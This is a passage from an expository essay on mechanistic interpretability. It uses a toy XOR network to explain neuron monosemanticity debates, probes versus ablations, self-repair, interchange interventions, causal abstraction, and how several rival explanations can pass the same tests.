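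An earlier project of Cammarata's, at OpenAI in 2023, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against treating the newer 90% figure as a jump from 1.7%, because the two figures measure different things. A fairer comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL, and that Cammarata now judges about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons to have one main meaning. The difference is still large, although the tools and the standard for success have both changed.

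Critics object most strongly to Cammarata's standard for a single-meaning neuron. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues that it is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Cammarata admits that the percentages depend on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". On 30 October he clarified that the famous neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common, as HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports.

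This is the same dispute as the one over h1, which seems to mix two things when described with OR and AND but is one thing when described as a count. Finding the better vocabulary is a real discovery because it predicts new cases. The V-shape reading predicts responses to pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains, which "cats and cars" does not. But an ingenious person can find a phrase to cover almost any mixture, so a phrase should be accepted only if it predicts new cases.

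Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, try to meet that demand. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each word through a few of its many alternative MLP blocks. They ran three kinds of test:

- They set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on every run, which raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9%.
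- They traced which earlier parts drive each neuron and which later parts use it, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.
- They had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested what the description could predict. A judge model used it to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.

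The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because a description that is much too broad, such as "religious text" for a neuron specific to one psalm, would usually pass a comparison with random passages. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off, put in the values that the description predicted for strong activations, and undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

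The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether it holds in 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. The share of neurons that a model has to keep falls with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number it has to keep rises about twentyfold. The number matters more to a person reading an explanation, because each neuron kept is one more item to understand.

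testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the results rest on. The main reason to look inside a model is to anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar situations, and a neuron that behaves tidily on ordinary documents may not do so on gibberish, on attempts to break the model's safeguards, or on patterns that it has to learn from the prompt itself.

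Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a compatible result by a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they look at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. Each MLP neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. They interpreted these lists, then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when the prompt is a question about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. These topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron contributes "John" to the output.

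They find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times, which this figure doesn't count. They also find that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts are still spread across neurons, since making the model get one wrong usually requires changing many of them, but the neurons involved generally stand for related concepts.

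Together, these studies make it hard to argue that neurons are unreadable. They don't rule out superposition, and they don't show that a list of neuron meanings is enough to explain a model.

### Reading the weights

Weights stay the same for every input, so a description of them would hold in every context, which a collection of examples can't guarantee. But a weight means little unless we know what it connects. In the XOR network, the −2 weight on h2 is informative only because we know h2 computes AND.

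Researchers can get around this by choosing features first and then calculating the weights between them. They multiply the network's own weights along each path from one feature to another and call the result a virtual weight. Virtual weights depend on the choice of features. For example, the weight from AND to the output is −2 in one of the three descriptions of the XOR network, −1 in another and 0 in the third.

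*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, also from the Transformer Circuits Thread, rewrites a whole one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters this way. The researchers replaced its MLP block with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the block's output from its input, and kept an error term for what the transcoder missed. They then wrote out every connection between words, positions, features and outputs, which produced about 331 million virtual weights.

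Many of these weights mean nothing. For example, when the model has read "ACETYLCHOLIN", the last piece of text is "IN" and the right continuation is "E". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This interference arises because thousands of features have to share a residual stream only 256 numbers wide.

To separate useful weights from noise, the researchers measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much removing it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much removing it worsens them. A weight's size was a poor guide to either. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of prediction error), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. Even so, the remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is about 50 million, about seventeen times the number of parameters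 in the original model. The researchers suspect that better features would allow a shorter description.

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weight matrices into a sum of simpler matrices, with the aim that each input needs only a few of them. The four input weights of the XOR network are all 1, so both neurons start from the same sum, x1 + x2. One simple matrix covers all four weights, so the shared addition is naturally a single part, though a neuron-by-neuron description has to list it twice.

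### Circuits

A circuit is meant to show how parts work together, which even a well-labelled list of parts doesn't do. To find one, researchers usually pick a task or a single prompt, calculate how much each active part contributes to later parts and to the output, discard the small contributions, and test what remains by intervention.

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers used this method on Claude as it completed a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Claude ended the second line with "rabbit". Time reports that words rhyming with "grab it" were already represented inside the model at the line break, and the rest of the second line led up to "rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to find a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Describing any single feature on its own could not have shown otherwise, because the finding is about when a feature becomes active and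 what it then affects.

A circuit built from learned features runs through an approximation of the network, so it leaves out whatever the approximation misses. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this approximation by tracing circuits directly through MLP neurons. They find that these neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

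Hu and colleagues give a reason to prefer circuits to any list of components. In some studies, a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant over training and across model sizes, even when different components carried it out. An explanation of the algorithm would then outlast one that names particular neurons. These findings don't settle whether only one circuit fits the evidence for a given task.

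### One true decomposition, or parts for a purpose

Much of this research assumes that a network has a correct set of parts to discover. Sharkey and colleagues, whom Williams and colleagues quote, write about "carving neural networks at their joints". On that assumption, feature splitting is a sign that the tools don't work yet.

Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a system has one correct decomposition. They favour explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models that divide it up differently, each suited to a different aim. On this view, feature splitting is no more a problem than having both road maps and street maps. A decomposition that helps to control a model's outputs may be poor for detecting deception.

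Whether neurons are the best parts to use seems to depend partly on the task. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons worked about as well as methods that need training for changing a model's behaviour, but they usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text.

The case for preferring one way of dividing a network into parts is stronger than Williams and colleagues allow, however. A network applies its fixed function, such as max(0, z), to each neuron separately, so the computation does something other than add and multiply only at the neurons. The XOR network, for example, calculates h2 at a definite step but never calculates OR. But later layers receive only weighted sums of neurons, so for them a direction is as good a part as a neuron, and a neuron's special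 role as a step in the calculation does not make it special as a carrier of meaning.

Cammarata has a more practical objection to choosing parts by purpose. Someone who wants to detect deception will look for a "deception" feature, but deceptive behaviour may be built from finer parts that don't match the word. He suggests that understanding the entire network may be easier than understanding only the part of interest, because each explained neuron constrains the explanations of those around it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, however, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to decompose models completely, but now gives priority to present-day safety problems and to describing models at several levels of abstraction.

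Nanda's worry applies to both approaches. According to Hindustan Times, he thinks it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture even if researchers can understand some of what each neuron does. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but part of a dangerous plan when it activates with one for socks. An incomplete list of parts can be enough for finding one fault, but not for ruling out every fault.

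Hu and colleagues suggest treating the choice of part as a hypothesis and testing it against the neighbouring levels. If a neuron seems to do a job, researchers can check whether the rest of the network can still do it without that neuron. If a pattern across many neurons seems to do it, they can check whether a few of those neurons are enough. Researchers can then keep what is right in pluralism and still reject a bad choice of parts.

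Different descriptions of the same XOR network suit different purposes. An engineer who wants to know what happens if h2 fails needs the neuron description, which correctly gives an output of 2 for (1, 1). An engineer who wants the network to compute OR instead does better with the description y = OR − AND, because removing the AND term leaves OR. In the network's weights, that means changing the −2 to −1.

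## Telling a part that is used from one that is only present

Neurons, directions and circuits are all ways to describe what a network contains. But a network can contain a part without using it, and an unused part is hardly one of the network's inner workings.

A small addition to the XOR network shows the difference. Add a third hidden unit, h3 = max(0, x1), which copies x1, and give it an outgoing weight of 0:

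y = h1 − 2·h2 + 0·h3

The output is the same as before for every input. The original network's hidden layer didn't distinguish (0, 1) from (1, 0). Now anyone can read x1 from h3, even though the output doesn't depend on h3.

Someone who found h3 without checking the weights might suppose that the network stores x1 in h3, passes x2 through if h3 is 0, and flips x2 if h3 is 1. That procedure does compute XOR, so the explanation predicts the right output for all four inputs even though it is false. In this network, a single zero weight shows that it is false, but nobody can check billions of weights that way, so researchers use tests, some much stricter than others.

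### Reading a variable out

The least demanding test is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a variable from a network's activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of those activations. On the enlarged XOR network, a linear probe would predict x1 perfectly by copying h3.

A probe can do well for reasons that have little to do with the network. If the task is to label words, it may just memorise each word's label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task in which researchers give words random labels and train a probe on those. If the probe learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its success is weak evidence of what the network represents.

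A linear probe's failure is also inconclusive. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a variable the probe can't recover may still be present in another form. For example, the inputs x1 and x2 determine their XOR, but no linear probe can read it from them. A probe with two hidden units could, but only by computing XOR itself, and a researcher might then mistakenly conclude that the network had represented it.

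A model can use a part from which information is hard to decode and ignore one from which it is easy to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the pieces of the image that contained objects influenced the model's answer, although probes could read the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, probes read the count from those pieces accurately, but changing them no longer affected the answer. Hu and colleagues cite a similar finding about the brain, that the category of a seen object can be decoded across much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

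This matters for probes that developers might use for safety. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analyses a probe that tells whether a language model is processing a true or a false statement. The features most closely aligned with the probe were often not the ones driving the model's behaviour. Features chosen for how active they were, as well as for their alignment with the probe, changed the behaviour nearly three times as often as features chosen for alignment alone. Such a probe could detect false statements well and still be a poor guide to why the model answers as it does.

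### Taking a part out

Researchers can test whether a network uses a part by removing it, which they call ablation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a part as necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it. Setting h3 to 0 changes nothing, whereas setting h2 to 0 changes the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found something like h3 in trained networks. Their small transformers completed strings of nested brackets, which requires identifying the most recently opened bracket that is still open. Probes could estimate how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of 0.67 in the harder versions of the task. Removing the directions that carried this information did not reduce accuracy. Blocking a single attention link, from the closing bracket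 to its partner, reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by about one.

Further interventions suggested that the attention block uses these same directions, which carry the depth information, to select which positions to attend to. So even if removing information at one point in a network does no harm, that doesn't prove the information is unused everywhere. The networks tested had two layers and performed tasks that depend on finding one matching item, and the gap may be smaller where a network has to combine several variables.

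"Removal" is also slightly misleading, because a unit always has some value and researchers have to choose a replacement, commonly zero, the unit's average, or its value on a randomly chosen input. The average of h2 over the four inputs is 0.25. Setting h2 to zero makes only the output for (1, 1) wrong, but setting it to 0.25 makes all four outputs wrong, giving −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The result depends on how it is measured, and Hu and colleagues treat this kind of dependence as the principle underlying all their others.

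### When the rest of the network reacts

Suppose a later layer of the XOR network had a backup unit, b = max(0, h1 − h2 − 1), with an output weight of −2. On ordinary inputs b is always 0. If someone sets h2 to 0 on the input (1, 1), b rises to 1 and cancels h1's contribution in place of h2, so the output stays at 0. Removing b alone has no effect either. Testing one unit at a time therefore makes both look useless, even though removing both raises the output to 2.

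Language models also compensate for damage, though less neatly. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled an attention layer, a later one increased its contribution and made up part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads, the units that work side by side within an attention block. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, so the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from text to text, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Possibly 30% of the effect came from a routine step that rescales the residual stream. Removing a contribution usually makes the total smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges what is left.

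Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that it does. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict, and the researchers gradually weakened those neurons' signal instead of deleting it. The later units that seemed to compensate had been opposing the signal all along, rather than switching on in response to damage, and their opposition weakened as the signal did.

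Of the 81 later units tested, 52 opposed the main neurons in this way and 16 reinforced them. But the researchers had selected units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so these counts are better evidence about one task than about self-repair in general.

Compensation makes a part look less important than it is, but removing a part can also make it look more important than it is. Suppose the 1 that h2 subtracts came from a separate unit k, which is always 1, so that h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − k). Setting k to 0 makes h2 equal to h1, and the outputs become 0, −1, −1 and −2. This breaks the network even though k carried no information about the inputs.

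Neuroscientists met this problem in songbirds. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) used a drug to silence a brain area called Nif in adult zebra finches, and the birds' songs broke down into something like the babbling of juveniles. But when the researchers destroyed Nif permanently, the birds sang almost normally two days later without having practised, so the effect of silencing Nif did not show that Nif helps to produce the song. Nif normally excites HVC, the area thought to generate the song's timing. Recordings showed that losing this input disrupted HVC's activity, which recovered over the following days along with the song. Similarly, rats lost a lever-pressing skill when the researchers silenced their motor cortex, but still had the skill when tested days after the researchers destroyed it.

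A trained network can't recover like this because its weights stay fixed. Deleting part of one shows only the immediate effect, as the bird researchers saw on the first day.

Removing parts in combination can reveal how they depend on one another. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) studied mice waiting to make a movement. During the wait, activity in both halves of a frontal motor area predicts what the mouse will do. As Hu and colleagues recount, briefly silencing one half disrupted its activity, which soon returned to normal. This result alone didn't show whether that half had recovered on its own. When the researchers silenced both halves, the activity didn't recover before the waiting period ended, so in the first experiment the intact half must have restored the silenced one.

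### Swapping in a value from another input

Even cleanly removing a part shows only that it matters. To find out what it does, Hu and colleagues want researchers to name the operation they think it performs and predict which later quantities will change if they are right, and which will not.

Researchers can do this with an *interchange intervention*. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the value of some part. They then run it on another input, the base, replacing the part's value with the recorded one. The unit k passes this test easily, because its value is 1 on every input and swapping it changes nothing. A swap can also test whether a part is sufficient for a behaviour, by moving its value into a run that lacks the relevant information. In the bracket networks, swapping in correct activations before the second layer's attention step restored none of the lost performance,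 while swapping them in just after that step restored all of it.

If h3 controls whether the network flips x2, then using (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, which changes h3 from 0 to 1, should make the network flip x2 and output 0, but it still outputs 1.

The success rate, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the hypothesis's prediction. Four inputs make 16 base-source pairs. The table compares the flipping story with the description y = OR − AND, where h2 stands for AND.

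| Hypothesis and swap | Swaps that change the part's value | Correct among those | Success rate over all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h3 decides whether to flip x2; swap h3 | 8 | 0 | 50% |
| y = OR − AND; swap h2, keep h1 fixed | 6 | 0 | 62.5% |
| y = OR − AND; swap h2, keep h1 − h2 fixed | 6 | 6 | 100% |

The 50% doesn't support the hypothesis about h3, because all eight successes come from swaps that put back the value h3 already had. Those swaps only confirm that the hypothesis gives the right outputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that if base and source are always the same input, the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. An average can also hide the fact that a hypothesis works well on some inputs and fails on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, therefore sort the inputs by how well a hypothesis holds on them, and then look for what distinguishes the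 failures.

The last two rows show that a swap may fail because someone chose the wrong parts. The formula OR − AND is right, but it fits the network only if OR corresponds to the direction h1 − h2 instead of the neuron h1.

### Matching a whole algorithm

*Causal abstraction* extends this test from one part to a complete algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define it for a network L, an algorithm H and a translation τ from the network's values to the algorithm's variables. H is an abstraction of L if, for every input x and every intervention that sets some internal values I to i,

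τ( L(x; I ← i) ) = H( τ(x); τ(I ← i) )

On the left, someone intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, someone translates the input and the intervention first, then runs the algorithm. Both procedures must give the same result.

In the XOR network, let τ read OR from h1 − h2 and AND from h2. If we set h2 to 0 on the input (1, 1) while keeping h1 − h2 at 1, the network outputs 1. Under τ, this intervention sets AND to 0 and leaves OR at 1, so the algorithm also outputs 1 − 0 = 1. Without interventions, the condition requires only that the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs, and the flipping story also meets that requirement.

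Real networks rarely satisfy the condition perfectly, so researchers report the success rate on swaps. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that computes AND correctly on all four inputs but passes only 26 of 32 swaps (81.25%). In a later variant by Geiger and colleagues, swaps failed only because each of two neurons mixed the two inputs. The mixture was a 20-degree rotation, and every swap succeeded once the researchers reversed it. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns such rotations automatically.

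One test of the method used a network that compares two pairs of items and reports whether both pairs match or both differ. The method found directions for "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal", and every swap gave the predicted result. It also got a perfect score on a language task, for a variable recording whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Closer analysis showed that this variable consisted of two separate records of which words were present, and that the network had not yet computed the relation between them.

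So a perfect score doesn't guarantee that someone has correctly identified what a part stands for. The score also depends on the choice of translation, τ, and a flexible enough τ can make almost any algorithm pass.

### Right outputs, wrong steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, have names for what the flipping story gets right and wrong. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has *explanatory faithfulness* to the extent that its steps also match the model's internal steps. Their formal definition of explanatory faithfulness compares the explanation's intermediate values at each layer with the model's activations, over some range of inputs.

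Comparing values on ordinary inputs isn't quite enough. An account could give the correct values for h1, h2 and h3 but describe the network as getting its output by flipping x2 whenever h3 is 1. Every value and output in the account would be right, even though the network never performs that flip. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say elsewhere that the causal structure has to match at each stage. That requirement is the important one, and checking it takes interventions.

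They also borrow three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when activations *represent* a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and changing the activations must be able to make the model mistake one case for another. h3 carries information about x1 but doesn't meet the other two criteria.

For an explanation to count as mechanistic, they set four conditions:

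- It is *model-level*, which means that it concerns the network and not the product around it.
- It is *ontic*, so it refers only to things that exist. Explaining a pen's fall by a push from the aether fails this condition.
- It is *causal-mechanistic*, tracing the steps from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to something real but gives no steps.
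- It is *falsifiable*, so evidence could show it to be wrong.

The flipping story arguably meets all four conditions. It concerns the network, h3 exists, the steps are complete, and one swap refutes it. The conditions define what kind of claim a mechanistic explanation is, so an explanation can meet them and still be false.

The model-level condition would also exclude the Claude Code faults, which lay in the software and instructions around the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this restriction an accident of the field's history and accept that explaining a whole system may take more than explaining the model.

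### If a network is mathematics

All these tests are usually described in terms of cause and effect. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* that this is, strictly speaking, a mistake. A network is a mathematical object that any number of machines can run. Each machine goes through a physical process with causes and effects, but the network is not identical to any of the machines. On this view, h2 does not cause the output to be 0, just as subtracting 2 does not cause 2 − 2 to be 0.

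Buijsman keeps the interventions. It is still true that if h2 were 0, the output for (1, 1) would be 2, and he thinks an explanation describes how quantities depend on each other in this way. It is harder for him to account for the direction of explanation. People explain outputs by inputs, but mathematical dependence can run both ways, and some tools calculate which change to an input would produce a desired output. Buijsman answers that every machine running the network must carry out the earlier steps before the later ones. This takes the direction of explanation from the physical process he had set aside, as he accepts, so his view is closer to the causal view than it first appears.

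The choice makes no practical difference to someone testing h3, since the swaps and their results are the same either way, but it matters when a machine malfunctions. If a chip miscalculates h2, we learn nothing about the mathematical network, but the chip's users still need an explanation.

The mathematical view also allows explanations that mention no parts. Buijsman's example is a theorem that three common statistical definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, except in special cases. It explains why a system that is perfectly fair by one definition is usually unfair by another. Similarly, the fact that no weighted sum can compute XOR explains why any network for this task needs at least one unit that does more than add. These explanations are informative, but the XOR explanation applies equally to the counting network and the differencing network, so it can't be used to tell which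 of them someone has.

### What an explanation has to deliver

If inner workings are parts that a network uses, an explanation has to identify the parts, give each one a role and show how the roles fit together. Hu and colleagues treat these as separate questions and expect researchers to revisit their original choice of parts as they answer them.

The flipping story specifies a part, its role and how it combines with x2, and it fails only in its predictions about swaps. An explanation therefore also has to predict the results of interventions that nobody used to construct it. Someone who understands the XOR network can predict that forcing h1 to 3 and h2 to 1 will give an output of 1, although no ordinary input produces those values.

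Ahmad and colleagues tested their account of self-repair by fitting a straight line to each later unit's response at three strengths of the main signal (normal, neutral and fully reversed). They then tried the strengths halfway between, and the lines predicted the new responses with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. When they pushed the signal beyond full reversal, the responses levelled off and the lines no longer fit, so they limit their claim to the range that ordinary inputs produce.

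## When several accounts of the same network pass the same tests

The XOR network has three exact descriptions: count − 2·AND, OR − AND, and one in which a feature for "exactly one input is on" is already the output and AND has no effect. OR − AND passed all 16 interchange interventions, which move an internal value from one run into another. The counting description also passes if the tester holds h1 fixed while swapping h2, and the "exactly one" description passes if the tester holds h1 − 2·h2 fixed instead. The interventions refute the account in which h3 decides whether to flip x2, but they don't rule out any of these three. Anyone who talks about "the" inner workings of this network has to say which account they mean, or why the choice doesn't matter.

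Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if exactly one candidate meets the standards the researchers have set. The paper sets aside accounts that answer different questions or work at different levels of abstraction, since those can all be true. By its definition, two accounts conflict if they are meant to explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

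### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that a computer could list nearly every candidate explanation. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried two strategies that researchers use on larger models.

One strategy, "where-then-what", looks for a circuit and then interprets it. Researchers applied it to a network that computes XOR. They deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and ran what was left as a separate network. In 85 cases, what was left still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each remaining neuron as a logic gate by deciding which of its activations count as 0 and which as 1.

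In the familiar two-neuron network, neuron h1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If only 0 counts as "off", h1 is an OR gate, and if only 2 counts as "on", it is an AND gate. The AND reading fails in this network because h2 is also AND, and two copies of AND can't distinguish (0, 0), where the output is 0, from (0, 1), where it is 1. In a larger network, another neuron may distinguish these inputs, and then both readings are consistent. Méloux and colleagues found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

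The other strategy, "what-then-where", starts from an algorithm and looks for a place in the network where it might be running. A network of this depth could implement 56 formulas for XOR using AND, OR and NOT. The researchers tested only two of these, searching for groups of neurons that gave the predicted result on every swap. They found 159 placements with perfect scores, including some for each formula.

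As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect placement. Networks trained on several gates at once had fewer explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

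The huge circuit-first totals are less alarming than they look, because the tests behind them are weak. A circuit only had to produce the right outputs by itself, and the gate labels only had to fit activations that ordinary inputs produce. By that standard, even the XOR network with the unused copy h3 has two perfect circuits, one that includes h3 and one that doesn't. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they passed tests that used interventions.

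### Different circuits, same copying

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can extract a circuit several times and check whether they get the same one. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their task, the model sees five random words followed by a target word, then ten other words, then the same five words again, and has to supply the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands and added a mixed control. They extracted three circuits for each condition in each model, 75 in total.

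The extraction method removes connections between components one at a time, leaving each out if the model's output barely changes without it. In the largest model, two circuits extracted for the same band shared on average 38.5% of the connections found in either, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The gap is small but statistically reliable, and someone comparing lists of connections might conclude that the model copies rare words by a slightly different mechanism.

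Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that it does. Connections found in only one band's circuits improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, swapping activations between inputs from different bands produced the predicted word at least 94% of the time, almost the same rate as swapping within a band. In those models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same analysis did detect the difference in small transformers that the researchers trained on a task requiring two different rules.

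Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the method picks one circuit from a class of interchangeable ones. They also conclude that this answers Méloux and colleagues' open question of whether the problem persists beyond toy models, but it answers only half of it. The attention heads known to carry out copying were mostly in the shared core, so many different lists of connections seem to describe the same algorithm in these models. Méloux and colleagues also found many algorithms for one network. Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't test whether a rival algorithm would fit their models equally well.

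Others may have missed the problem because many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component, including those the extraction method rejected. Testing the connections common to all five conditions this way raised their apparent accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points.

### The dispute over group multiplication

In the best-documented case of rival explanations, researchers trained networks to combine elements of a *group*. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, where one element changes nothing and every element can be undone by some element. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group called S5, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The network receives two rearrangements and has to name the result.

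Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained such networks through representation theory, which replaces the elements of a group with matrices so that combining elements becomes multiplying matrices. On their account, the network converts both inputs to matrices, multiplies them, and finds the answer whose matrix matches the product. They checked this by examining the weights and by ablation.

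Later that year, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) studied the same task and described a different mechanism. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, and a coset is the set formed by combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element. For example, all the rearrangements that send object 2 to place 4 make up a coset. In this account, each neuron handles one coset. The contributions from the two inputs cancel if the result belongs to that coset, so an active neuron is evidence that the answer lies outside it. With enough neurons, the network can rule out every answer but one.

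Multiplying matrices and eliminating answers sound like different algorithms, but interventions didn't show which one the network used. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not be right. The effects were in the same direction as before, so the researchers compared the accounts using a measure that Gross and colleagues had introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

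The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. Wu and colleagues' program for doing so works in four steps:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes.
2. For each input, it calculates how far the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for any other.
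3. It calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can depart from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than that limit. The real network must be right on all of these.

The result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. It has to be valid even if the explanation is false, so nobody can get a good score by simply asserting that the network is accurate. An explanation does well if the guarantee is close to the true accuracy and the program runs quickly, since a shorter run makes a shorter proof. Trying all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements gives a perfect guarantee without any understanding of the network, but it is slow. An explanation can save time by showing that the network must handle many inputs the same way, so that checking one of them is enough. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that a shorter proof usually gives a looser guarantee.

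Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. Checking a network's accuracy by trying every input took 2.2 seconds on average. The coset account guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network, and they couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either, because it treats the step where neurons apply max(0, z) as a black box. Checking with their own account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. It guaranteed nothing for about half, and inspection showed that many of those networks don't fit the account.

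Their account starts from a small set of vectors that the group's matrices shuffle among themselves. In the simplest case for S5, these can be five evenly spaced points. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have this form exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions. Both teams had therefore been right about single neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. The new account also explains a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues. Networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix far more often than another of the same size, apparently because the common kind needs only 25 neurons and the rare kind needs 100.

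A tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of 0% isn't strong evidence against one, because whoever turns the informal account into a program may do it too pessimistically. Wu and colleagues say this caveat applies to their own treatment of the coset account. Even in the one-layer transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, which find the largest of several numbers, small errors with no pattern added up and weakened the guarantees. The measure also wouldn't help us choose between the three descriptions of the XOR network, because all three are exact.

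### A translation that does the work itself

Causal abstraction tests a whole algorithm by swaps, using a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. If researchers are allowed to use any translation, even the flipping story can pass the test.

Take the XOR network with the extra unit h3 = max(0, x1), which has an output weight of 0. Replace its three activations with three new quantities:

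a = h3

b = h1 − h3

c = h2 − max(0, h1 − 1)

On ordinary inputs, a equals x1, b equals x2 and c is 0. No information is lost, because h1 is a + b, h2 is c + max(0, a + b − 1), and h3 is a. Now we can treat a as the variable that decides whether to flip x2 and repeat the swap that refuted the flipping story before. The base input (0, 1) has a = 0 and b = 1. When we replace its a with the value 1 from the input (1, 0) and translate back, h1 becomes 2, h2 becomes 1, and the network outputs 0, as the story predicts. All 16 swaps now match the story's predictions, raising its score from 50% to 100%, although the output still doesn't depend on h3.

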